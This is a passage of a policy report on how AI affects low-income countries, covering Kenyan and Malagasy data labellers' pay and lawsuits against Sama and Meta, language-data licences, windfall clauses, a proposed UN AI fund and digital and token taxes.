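Workers in Madagascar, a low-income country, do similar work for French companies. *The Problem with Annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) found that labellers there typically earned about €96 to €126 a month. Some watched shop cameras for a French product sold as AI that detects theft. In Ghana, Meta's moderators earned about £64 a month before bonuses, the Guardian and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in 2025.

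Working hours can change at short notice. Documents filed in a new Kenyan lawsuit show a seven-hour schedule at Sama with a 46-minute break and 28 minutes for "well-being". By January 2026 the working day was eight hours and 26 minutes, with a 30-minute break.

The evidence of psychological harm is strongest for moderators. Ian Kanyanya, a Kenyan psychiatrist, diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of those suing Meta. According to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*, he said many were still in a precarious state about a year after they had stopped moderating. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. Because these moderators were suing and had volunteered to be examined, the figures don't show how common such illness is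 among all moderators. Meta and its contractors deny the claims and say professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States who had brought a similar complaint.

### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry reply that these jobs pay workers more than any other job they could get. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, said that paying much more would "distort local labor markets".

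Some good evidence supports the defence. The economists David Atkin, Antoinette Schoar and Kumar Wahnschafft ran a randomised trial with Sama in Nairobi. Young people who were offered Sama's training and a job referral later earned more, and were less often unemployed, than a comparison group. Sama also raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238) a month in August 2025, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project based at Oxford University. That was nearly twice the legal minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi.

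The legal minimum wage is a low standard, especially in Uganda, where the government last set it in 1984, at a sum now worth less than $2 a month. Fairwork also compares pay with a living wage, which should cover a family's basic needs. Sama said it used a standard method to calculate a living wage, but it left the worker's dependants out of the food budget. Its salary floor is below independent estimates that include them.

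A monthly salary also overstates what people earn if the work stops. Fairwork's interviewees described being "benched" between projects, and AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* explains that benched workers are unpaid but must stay on call, so they can't easily take another job. Someone on Sama's lowest salary who was benched for three months of the year would average $179 a month.

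Fairwork scored Sama 3 out of 10 in 2025, down from 5 in 2023. It gave points for pay, conditions and contracts, but none for management or representation. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 improvements the company had promised. The score is limited evidence because Sama did not let the researchers into its offices and the 32 workers they interviewed were not a random sample. Fairwork also withholds a point when it lacks proof that a standard was met, so a missing point does not prove abuse.

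People can also take a job they prefer to the alternatives without knowing what it involves. One moderator told the court that nobody warned him in his interview, and that on his first day he watched a video of Boko Haram fighters killing five men. He stayed because he did not want to lose the job. Janah's worry about distorted labour markets would be some reason not to pay American wages in Nairobi, but it is a poor argument against paying an extra $2 an hour for work that can make people ill.

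### The Kenyan court cases

Kenya's courts have gone further than any others in Africa in deciding whether a technology company is responsible for its contractors' workers. None of the cases had led to compensation by late 2026.

| Who is suing | Since | What they claim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa | May 2022 | Human trafficking, poor conditions and union busting by Sama and Meta | Court postponed its ruling in February |
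| 183 moderators who lost their jobs at Sama | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, and a ban on rehiring them | Court postponed its ruling in February |
| Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group | December 2022 | Facebook spread hatred during the Tigray war | Due back in court on 12 November |
| 30 former Sama workers | By August 2026 | Forced labour, and secrecy agreements that should be void | Just begun |

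Meta has argued throughout that Kenyan courts cannot hear claims against it because it is not registered in Kenya. In the labour cases, it also argues that it never employed the moderators. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, traces how judges rejected the argument about Kenya's courts. In 2023 a labour court judge called Meta the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. Mediation failed later that year. The Court of Appeal let both labour cases go ahead in September 2024, and the High Court did the same for the Ethiopian case in April 2025.

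Justice Nduma Nderi was due to rule in both labour cases on 12 February 2026 but adjourned them without setting a date, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* says the adjournment slowed progress towards a trial.

The Ethiopian case shows that poor moderation can also harm the people whom posts target. Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021 after Facebook posts called him a "snake" and linked him to Tigrayan rebels. His son and the other claimants want a $1.6 billion restitution fund and enough moderators who know the local languages. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the case began. That reasoning protects people only where a platform has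 some local presence, which gives a cautious company a reason to avoid having one.

The newest case involves both labour and privacy. Sama's workers labelled video from Meta's smart glasses, and the AI Incident Database records that they saw nudity, sex and bank cards, sometimes in footage of people who did not know they were being filmed. After press reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which announced 1,108 redundancies in April 2026 (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). Sama blamed changes in its client's programmes. The workers say Sama made them redundant after they protested about the content, and they are asking for 100 million Kenyan shillings (about $770,000) each.

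Sama is closing down and selling its assets, and it blames the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Winning a case against Sama alone may therefore be worth very little, so the claimants' hopes depend mostly on Meta being found liable. The roughly 300 Ugandans who worked for Sama in 2025 have probably lost more than anyone in a low-income country has gained from the litigation so far.

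### What the workers are asking for

More than 150 moderators who worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance voted in May 2023 to form what became the African Content Moderators Union. Kenya also has a Data Labelers Association, and a Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators began in Nairobi in 2025 with members in countries including Ghana, the Philippines and Turkey. The alliance wants limits on daily exposure to disturbing material, realistic quotas, round-the-clock counselling and a living wage. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a rights group that works on African technology, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter outsourcing rules.

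Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. But Parliament has been considering a business law amendment bill that Fairwork says could limit outsourcing firms' liability for abuses, and 35 workers have challenged the bill in court. Gathimba argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so much that it has in effect sided with Meta.

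The government's fear is reasonable, since clients can leave, and Rwanda or Uganda has even less power than Kenya to stop them. This is a reason to attach the obligations to the AI company, whichever country does the work. A rule that raises costs only in Kenya can move the job to Accra, but Meta would not save on pay or counselling by moving if it owed workers the same in both places.

### Is AI taking over the labelling?

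AI already does much of the simplest labelling. In 2023 Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT classified texts more accurately than workers hired online, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method, published in 2022, has a model judge which answers are harmful, a task that people used to do. The World Bank used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to label data for its 2026 report on AI.

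This has not yet ended human labelling. CloudFactory, which started in Kenya in 2014 with tasks such as transcription, has moved since 2024 into AI work that includes tracking shoplifters and identifying whales, according to The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025). Before Sama's collapse, the consultancy Genesis forecast that Kenya's 35,000 outsourcing jobs could grow to 100,000 within three or four years. Sama's redundancies followed the loss of a client and are not evidence of automation.

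Data labelling is getting harder, and AI companies increasingly want doctors, lawyers and programmers to judge their models' answers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general labellers and said it would hire many more specialists. Low-income countries have few specialists to spare. One job their workers could keep is judging answers in languages such as Chichewa or Amharic, in which models are weak and cannot reliably check their own answers.

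### Who controls the data

A recording, unlike a labeller's time, can be copied without limit, so its owner has the most bargaining power before handing it over. The three kinds of data that AI developers most want from poor countries need different protection.

**Language recordings** are the least dangerous data to share, and speakers gain if models learn from them. Projects usually publish them under an open licence that lets anyone use them for free. Volunteers in Rwanda recorded more than 2,000 hours of Kinyarwanda for Mozilla's Common Voice project under such a licence, so the world's richest companies could use the recordings as freely as local developers could.

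Several groups have written data licences that give users in African or developing countries better terms than users elsewhere. The Esethu licence lets African organisations use a set of isiXhosa recordings free but charges commercial users from elsewhere, and the money pays for more recordings. It comes from a team that includes Lelapa AI, the South African maker of InkubaLM. The Nwulite Obodo licence, from the University of Pretoria, gives users in developing countries open terms, while those in rich countries are expected to give something back. Both licences are new, and there is not yet evidence that either can raise much money.

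A data trust goes further. It is a legal body that holds data on behalf of the people who supplied it and decides who may use it and on what terms. Malawi's National Language Data Trust could do this for its 10,000 hours of Chichewa, but only if speakers as well as broadcasters have a say, because people who phone in to a radio programme rarely own the copyright in it.

The most convincing example of community control over data comes from New Zealand, a rich country. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected over 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018, refused to sell it to technology companies, and built its own speech recognition. Its licence allows only uses that benefit Māori. Te Hiku had money, engineers and its community's trust, a combination few language groups in Niger or Malawi could match today.

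**Health records** can expose a person's HIV status, so consent and security matter more than payment. Letting a company train or test its software on the ministry's server and take away only the results is safer than exporting the records. The results can also reveal personal details, so the ministry still has to check them. Some aid agreements now ask governments for health data, and a government that refuses risks losing aid.

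Government archives, such as court rulings, crop surveys and old newspapers, pose less risk to individuals. The mistake a ministry is most likely to make is to give one company exclusive use of them in return for free scanning. It should insist on getting its own copy of the scans and the right to share them with others.

National law mostly protects individuals rather than communities. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless the regulator allows otherwise. Kenya's law has had more visible results. Worldcoin, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scanned Kenyans' irises in exchange for digital tokens worth about $50. In May 2025 the High Court ordered it to delete the scans because it had not obtained valid consent. The data regulator confirmed in March 2026 that it was also investigating Meta's smart glasses, according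 to HapaKenya (2026). Neither country's law would help the speakers of a language whose folk tales a developer copied from the web.

### When restrictions shut a language out

The main objection to charging is that AI companies can do without a small language, and they might if it would bring in little revenue. Suppose a third of Malawi's 22 million people are online, 0.7% of those use a company's chatbot (the 2025 rate for low-income countries), and one user in 20 pays $5 a month. The company would take in about $154,000 a year. Paying $100,000 for Chichewa recordings, roughly what 10,000 hours cost at Malawi's price, would use up eight months of that revenue, not counting legal fees. Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, gave OpenAI data and volunteers' time instead of charging, so that GPT-4 would learn Icelandic.

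The objection is strong against licences that need a separate negotiation for every language, because the paperwork may deter companies more than the fee. It is weaker against a fee that starts only when a product earns a certain amount in the language. A company that spends billions on training and promises to benefit all of humanity also can't easily say that $100,000 is too much for a language with well over ten million speakers.

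Charging for data also works only when companies ask to use it. Developers have trained models on huge amounts of text from the web without permission, and a Malawian broadcaster has little chance of finding out whether its recordings were included. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but the summary covers mainly the largest sources, so a small African website would probably not appear in it.

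### A standard that outsiders could check

Fairwork's five principles (pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation) already cover most of what a labour standard needs. But Fairwork scores contractors, while the client sets the price and deadline. A fuller standard would require the AI company, as the client, to publish the following.

| Subject | What the AI company would publish |
|---|---|
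| Pay | The lowest take-home hourly pay in each country, next to a living wage that counts dependants |
| Price | The hourly rate it pays the contractor |
| Health | The daily limit on disturbing material, and how long counselling lasts after the job ends |
| Security | The notice and severance pay workers get if the client leaves |
| Secrecy | The text of its non-disclosure agreements, with exceptions for doctors, unions, regulators and courts |
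| Liability | Its agreement to face claims in the country where the work is done |
| Data | Each language data set it uses, with the licence and any payment |

The leading companies publish very little about the pay and conditions of their data workers. Google DeepMind goes furthest on pay. In 2022 it described how it had adopted guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, that call for pay above the local living wage. Anthropic says in its models' safety documents that it works only with platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", but it gives no wage, country or number of workers. Meta says its contractors must pay above industry standards and provide trained counsellors on site, according to Ground News' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*. Industry standards can be very low, so this does not guarantee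 a living wage. OpenAI told TIME in 2023 that Sama was responsible for the pay and mental health care of the Kenyan workers who labelled its data.

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford University, rated ten major developers on what they disclose, including labellers' wages, locations and protections. On average the companies met 17% of the criteria on labour. Contractors' secrecy agreements make the gaps harder to fill. One Sama exit form, for example, barred former workers from discussing the company or their work for five years. Until an AI company publishes its wage for each country, a labeller in Gulu or Antananarivo can't tell whether she is earning what the company promised in its policy.

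## Sharing the revenue: promises, funds and taxes

A labeller in Antananarivo with a living wage and a Malawian data trust that charges for its recordings would both earn money from AI, but only as suppliers. The profits belong to the AI companies' shareholders, very few of whom live in low-income countries. Some of that money could still reach a country such as Malawi if companies promised a share of their profits in advance, if governments and companies paid into a common fund, or if Malawi taxed the AI services its people use.

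| Route | What it needs to work | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's promise | A binding contract, signed before the profits arrive, and an outside body able to enforce it | The company, by not signing |
| A common fund | Donors, and a rule for dividing the money | The rich governments and companies that would have to pay |
| A tax on local use | Enough sales to tax, and a way to collect from a firm with no local office | The US government, by threatening tariffs, and companies that would rather leave a small market |

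### How a windfall clause works

A windfall clause is an AI company's promise to give away a set share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out how such a promise could operate. The company would sign a contract with an outside body, which would receive the money and spend it for the common good.

Companies have to make the promise early, when they have only a tiny chance of earning trillions of dollars and so give up little by signing part of the money away. In *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the same work, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. They estimated the expected cost of signing at less than $1 billion in present value, not far above what the most generous American companies already gave away in a year.

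O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds as shares of world output, so that ordinary economic growth would not trigger the clause. As with income tax bands, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. They offered these numbers as an illustration. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly its level in 2026.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Share of the profit in this band given away | Total owed at the top of the band |
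|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $2.17 trillion |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% | No upper limit |

A company would give away about 10% of its profits if they equaled 2% of world output, and about 18% if they equaled 10% of world output.

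### What the clause would yield today

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, with profits above the lowest threshold. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output. AI has since pushed the chip designer Nvidia well past the threshold. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to the news agency Xinhua. Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or about 0.22% of world output.

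Nvidia has not signed a windfall clause. If it had, it would owe nothing on the first $120 billion of profit and 1% of the remaining $141 billion. That comes to $1.4 billion, or about 0.5% of its total profit. The amount would be $1.5 billion if world output were estimated at $115 trillion and $1.3 billion at $130 trillion. The clause applies to profit before income tax, but the Nvidia figure used here is after tax, so the amount owed might be half a billion dollars higher.

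The $1.4 billion would come to less than $2 for each of the roughly 740 million people in low-income countries, or about 17 cents for each person in the world. A simpler promise would raise more at this level of profit. When Google prepared to go public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to its charitable work. One per cent of Nvidia's profit would be $2.6 billion, nearly twice what the clause would produce.

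The clause is meant for a world in which one company earns more than a trillion dollars a year, the level at which the 20% rate begins to apply. Nvidia would need 4.6 times its present profit to reach that level. If its profits doubled every year, which would be very hard at that size, it would take a little over two years.

It also matters which companies sign, because those whose mission statements mention humanity are not necessarily the ones with the profits. In early 2025, some leading model developers were still losing money, while the firms selling them chips were already highly profitable. A clause signed only by chatbot makers could therefore pay nothing for years, even as Nvidia's shareholders grew rich from the same boom.

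### Would a company that rich keep its word?

O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated several ways a company might try to dodge the clause. The clause could cover the whole group's profits, so a company couldn't hide them in a subsidiary. A binding clause would create a debt, so the company couldn't lawfully pay everything out to shareholders first. If it sold the technology to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit. They accept that other loopholes probably remain.

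Saffron Huang and Sam Manning make a more basic objection in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, published by the Collective Intelligence Project. They argue that a company earning more than 1% of world output would have enough political power to overturn or ignore the clause. They also doubt that governments would let a company grow that large. The Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4% of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the US government broke it up. Britain eventually nationalised the East India Company.

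Huang and Manning also object that the clause requires too little, but they make an error. They write that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. The 1.81% is a share of world output, so the donation would be about 18% of profits. That is a large sum, so their case against the clause depends on whether anyone could make the company pay.

For low-income countries, a government takeover could be as bad as a broken promise, because the new owner would answer to its own voters. One recent proposal shows how sharing can be limited to a single country. OpenAI's chief executive has suggested giving the US government about 5% of the company, according to Morin (2026), a newsletter relaying a Financial Times report. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. The plan as reported would put it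 in an American fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays a yearly dividend to the state's residents.

### Sharing ownership earlier

Huang and Manning prefer to spread ownership before wealth concentrates, an approach they call predistribution. Their suggestions include giving more people a stake in AI companies, pooling computing power across countries, and supporting more languages before a model's release. O'Keefe and colleagues also considered having companies give shares instead of cash.

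Shares have the advantage that a fund already holding them doesn't depend on the company deciding later to pay. If a global fund owned the 5% of OpenAI that its chief executive offered Washington, and could spend 4% of the stake's value each year, it would have $1.7 billion a year. That is slightly more than the clause would bring in from Nvidia. If the money were divided equally among everyone in the world, about $150 million a year would go to low-income countries.

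A company that reinvests its earnings pays no dividends, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise cash, and their price could collapse. Low-income governments could not afford stakes of this size, so a company or a rich government would have to give them away, and existing shareholders would bear the cost. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a group of governments buys shares across the AI supply chain and distributes the dividends internationally. The fund would then grow when AI companies did, which is probably also when AI would be disrupting poor countries' economies most.

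### Who has signed

No major AI company had committed to a windfall clause by the start of 2025, when the forecasting site Metaculus resolved *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) as "No". No leading company is known to have signed one since.

OpenAI came closest, with an original structure that capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to its nonprofit. Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring and instead gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, a stake in the company. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their own shares to charity, but these personal pledges don't bind the company.

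O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that companies would become less willing to sign as large profits came into view, and that has happened. The clause once cost almost nothing to sign, but it would now cost Nvidia over a billion dollars a year, which its directors would have to justify to shareholders. The argument that the clause is legal under American corporate law also relied partly on its low expected cost. Smaller developers that still lose money are the best candidates to sign because the clause would still cost them little.

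### Paying for cooperation

Benefit-sharing, which is broader than profit-sharing, means deliberately transferring AI's gains, as money, access or technology, to countries that the market would leave out. Dennis and colleagues favour starting with modest, low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure and tools for health or farming, while governments negotiate something more ambitious. They note that money is the most flexible thing to transfer, because a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more, such as a road.

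They also explain why a rich country might agree. It could want to help, but it could also want allies, customers or support for its safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) describes a package with three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and taking measures to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

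Combining safety with sharing makes the package more acceptable in Washington or Beijing, but less likely to help the poorest countries. Nuclear powers had reason to offer something to states that might one day build a bomb. Nobody fears that Burundi will train a dangerous frontier model, so promising not to do so gives it very little bargaining power. India or the United Arab Emirates could bargain for much more. A low-income country's cooperation becomes more valuable if the agreement also covers things it controls, such as minerals, votes at the United Nations, or access to data.

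Accepting help can also harm a country. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit-sharing to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, argue that rivalry between the United States and China already shapes how AI's benefits spread. A government that accepts American chips and credits might also be agreeing to turn away Chinese models, which are currently the best ones it can download and keep.

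Researchers hoped that the New Delhi summit in February 2026 would turn these ideas into firm arrangements. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) urged India to use the summit for "concrete benefit-sharing mechanisms". The summit's declaration promised no money.

### The UN's $3 billion fund

The United Nations has made the most specific proposal for a common fund. In 2024, a UN advisory body recommended one to "put a floor under the AI divide". *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General's report on how to pay for it, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". Countries in the two lowest tiers usually have weak digital infrastructure and offer investors too little return. For them, the report suggests a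 small amount of local computing power, supplemented by cloud services and paid for with money from their own budgets, charities or aid.

The UN Secretary-General's report also lists ways to raise money for AI capacity building, which dig.watch summarises in *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Some, such as voluntary contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, would bring in new money. Others would mainly change when or how existing money arrives.

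**Development bonds** let a fund borrow from investors now and repay them with donors' later contributions. Donors have financed vaccines this way since 2006. The method is useful when speed matters, but donors eventually have to cover the full amount plus interest.

**Debt relief** would cancel part of what a country owes if the country spent that money on AI instead. This would help a government that was going to repay, but one already failing to repay would have to find the cash for AI elsewhere, perhaps from clinics, to cancel a debt it was never going to settle.

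**Grants tied to results** release money as a country meets agreed targets. Donors like the accountability, but a ministry may miss the first target because it needs the money to buy computers and train staff.

According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target in New Delhi of $3 billion for the fund, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. The five largest American spenders on AI infrastructure are due to invest about that much every day and a half in 2026.

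No money appears to have been pledged or paid so far. In another speech Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*, from the Nairobi news site Eastleigh Voice. In November 2026 governments and companies met in Barbados for a summit on AI safety. Participants proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, and the closing statement called for more investment in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), which mentions no pledge. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

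So far there is a network, which institutions from 19 countries and organisations founded in Geneva on 5 July 2026, with UN support, to share courses, computing and data, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Ethiopia was among the signatories. The university's account gives no budget. In Africa, the initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035 is further along. UNDP (2026) described an October visit to the African Development Bank as moving it "from launch to delivery", and Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, reports that work will start in five countries.

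### Why donors hesitate

The governments that would have to pay for a UN fund are the ones least keen on a UN role in AI. In November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming that role. The United States and the European Union had objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported. Developing countries can win such votes, but the votes do not oblige anyone to pay into a fund.

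Even popular funds struggle to raise the money they request. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has saved millions of lives, but in November 2025 donors pledged only about $11 billion of the $18 billion it sought. An AI fund has no such record, and its most obvious achievements would be chips and training courses.

Rich countries could skip the fund, tax AI profits at home and increase their aid. Dennis and colleagues consider this the simplest option because the tax offices and aid agencies already exist. They also point out its weakness. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income. The United States, where most AI profits arise, gave far less and has since closed its main aid agency.

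### How the rule for dividing money decides who benefits

A fund's designers have to decide whether to give every state the same amount, give every person the same amount, or give more to poorer countries, which O'Keefe and colleagues left open. The choice matters more to low-income countries than most of the details negotiators argue about. The table divides the UN's $3 billion under four rules. It assumes that there are about 130 developing countries with 6.8 billion people, and that roughly 40% of the world's extremely poor people live in low-income countries.

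| Rule | Share for low-income countries | Amount | Per person in those countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every person in developing countries | 11% | $330 million | $0.44 |
| The same for every developing country | 19% | $580 million | $0.78 |
| In proportion to people in extreme poverty | 40% | $1.2 billion | $1.62 |
| Only countries with a national AI strategy, by population | 0.35% | $10 million | $0.01 |

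Under the last rule, Rwanda would get the entire $10 million that goes to low-income countries, because it is the only one that has published a strategy. India, Brazil and the other larger countries with a strategy would get nearly everything else. (This assumes that countries with a strategy have 4 billion people between them.) A government with a plan should spend money better, but a fund could avoid this result by first paying for countries to write a strategy.

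Existing funds allocate money by need and by quality of government. The Global Fund considers a country's disease burden and national income, so poor countries with many HIV infections get more. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries gives more per person to governments that it rates as better run. That protects money from waste but also penalises people who live under bad governments.

Giving every country the same amount has political appeal because each government has one vote at the United Nations. Burundi would receive $23 million, the same as India. This could be the best of the four options for a small low-income country, but it would be a poor one for Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

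A fund could also bypass governments. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, has developed plans for a Windfall Trust that would pay people an income, starting with the most economically vulnerable and eventually giving everyone in the world a minimum income. Cash sent to phones would reach people whose government is at war with them. But 37% of adults in low-income countries don't own a phone, and a payment of $1.62 a year would hardly justify the cost of sending it. Such payments make sense only if AI profits reach the top bands of the windfall clause.

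### Why countries without AI companies can tax so little

A government could tax AI instead of relying on promises and donors. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments at every level. Ten of them fall on data centres, their owners or cloud providers, through charges on buildings, electricity, water and emissions. Others fall on chips, companies' revenue or employers who automate jobs. A government in Malawi could use few of these, because almost everything they would tax is in other countries.

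The largest loss is tax on profits. Tax treaties usually let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office or factory. An AI company can sell throughout Malawi without one. Its engineers pay income tax in California, and it pays property tax on its data centres in Virginia. When the IMF discussed AI taxes in October 2026, one of the main worries was that big technology companies' profits were concentrated in a few countries, according to the Thai business site bangkokbiznews (2026).

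This leaves taxes on sales to local users. Malawi can apply its ordinary sales tax to chatbot subscriptions, but its own citizens would pay most of it. It can also charge the chatbot company a percentage of what the company earns in Malawi.

### Digital services taxes

A digital services tax takes a small share of a company's revenue from local customers and ignores its profit, which the company books elsewhere. In 2020 the African Tax Administration Forum, which brings together the continent's tax authorities, published a model law with a suggested rate of 1% to 3%.

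Kenya introduced such a tax in January 2021 at 1.5%. It raised about $12 million in one fiscal year, less than 0.1% of the country's tax revenue. That amount implies taxable sales of around $800 million, most of them presumably from services other than AI. At the end of 2024 Kenya replaced it with a 30% tax on foreign digital companies' profits, which are assumed to be 10% of their Kenyan sales, so the tax comes to 3% of sales.

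Malawi would get almost nothing from the same tax. The earlier estimate was that an AI company might take in $154,000 a year there, and 3% of that is about $4,600. If Malawians took up AI at the same rate as people in rich countries, and the same proportion paid, the tax would bring in about $165,000. Collecting it could easily cost more than that, and a company facing legal fees larger than its local revenue might leave. A low-income country would therefore do better to include AI in a simple tax on all foreign digital services than to write a separate tax for AI.

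Companies can also pass the tax on. Google, for example, adds a surcharge to advertisements shown in several countries with digital services taxes. A tax on revenue also takes money from companies that are making a loss.

The US government treats these taxes as discrimination against American companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. India had abolished its levy on online advertising that April. Kenya is much more vulnerable than either country. The United States imported about $740 million of Kenyan goods in 2024, so an extra tariff of 2% would amount to nearly $15 million, more than Kenya's tax had raised in a year. Tariffs hardly threaten a country such as Burundi, which sells very little to America, but it also has hardly any digital sales to tax.

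### Token taxes

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models, charged on tokens, the units of text they process. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, an announcement of a talk by Lucas Irwin, defines it as a surcharge at the point of sale. The tax is attractive because AI companies already count tokens to bill customers, and because profit is much easier to move between countries on paper than token use is.

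Interest in taxing AI has so far come mostly from rich countries. In August 2026, a British think tank proposed a tax on AI tokens to help repair the UK's public finances (McElroy, 2026, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*). At the IMF, the argument for taxing AI was that it would slow the replacement of workers, and the argument against was that it would also slow growth in productivity and wages. Slowing the replacement of workers would protect few jobs in a low-income country with few office workers.

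Poor countries would care most about three features of the design.

The first is whether the tax is a fixed amount per token or a percentage of the price. A tax of $0.10 per million tokens would more than double the price of the basic model, which is $0.07, but add only 2% to the $5 price of the stronger one. The basic model is the one most people in low-income countries can afford. A percentage tax would raise both prices by the same proportion. Under either tax, speakers of languages such as Amharic would pay more for the same answer, because their text takes more tokens.

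Where the tax is due matters even more. If Britain or the United States taxed tokens where the company is based, a clinic in Malawi would help pay for British or American public services. If the tax were due where the user is, Malawi would keep the revenue. But the health and education service for 100,000 people described earlier would spend $84,000 a year on basic tokens, so a 10% tax would collect $8,400 a year from Malawi's own ministry.

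A sales tax collects nothing from free use, but a tax on every token would give the company a reason to withdraw its free plan from the countries where users bring in the least money.

Companies could also reduce the tax by redesigning their tokenisers, as OpenAI's change for Gujarati showed, or by charging a flat monthly fee. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine makes no purchase.

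Rich countries could make better use of the idea by collecting the tax from their own users and sending part of it abroad. France has charged a small levy on air tickets since 2006, which has helped pay for medicines in poor countries. A 1% charge would raise $1 billion on every $100 billion of AI sales. If a tenth of that went to low-income countries, they would receive $100 million, several thousand times what Malawi could raise alone. But the money would again depend on foreign parliaments.

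Saadoun (2026) notes in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both floated proposals that would raise taxes on companies that benefit from AI. Saadoun, an adviser at Human Rights Watch, sees a UN treaty as the chance to build a fairer system for taxing technology multinationals.

### The UN tax convention

African governments have put far more effort into that treaty than into the AI fund. Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, proposed the resolution that started the process, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2023 by 111 votes to 46. Most rich countries voted against it, preferring to keep negotiating at the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy. A 2021 OECD plan would have moved some rights to tax the largest multinationals to the countries where their customers are. Kenya and Nigeria refused to join, partly because it would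 have brought them little revenue and required them to give up their digital taxes. The plan then stalled because the United States did not support it.

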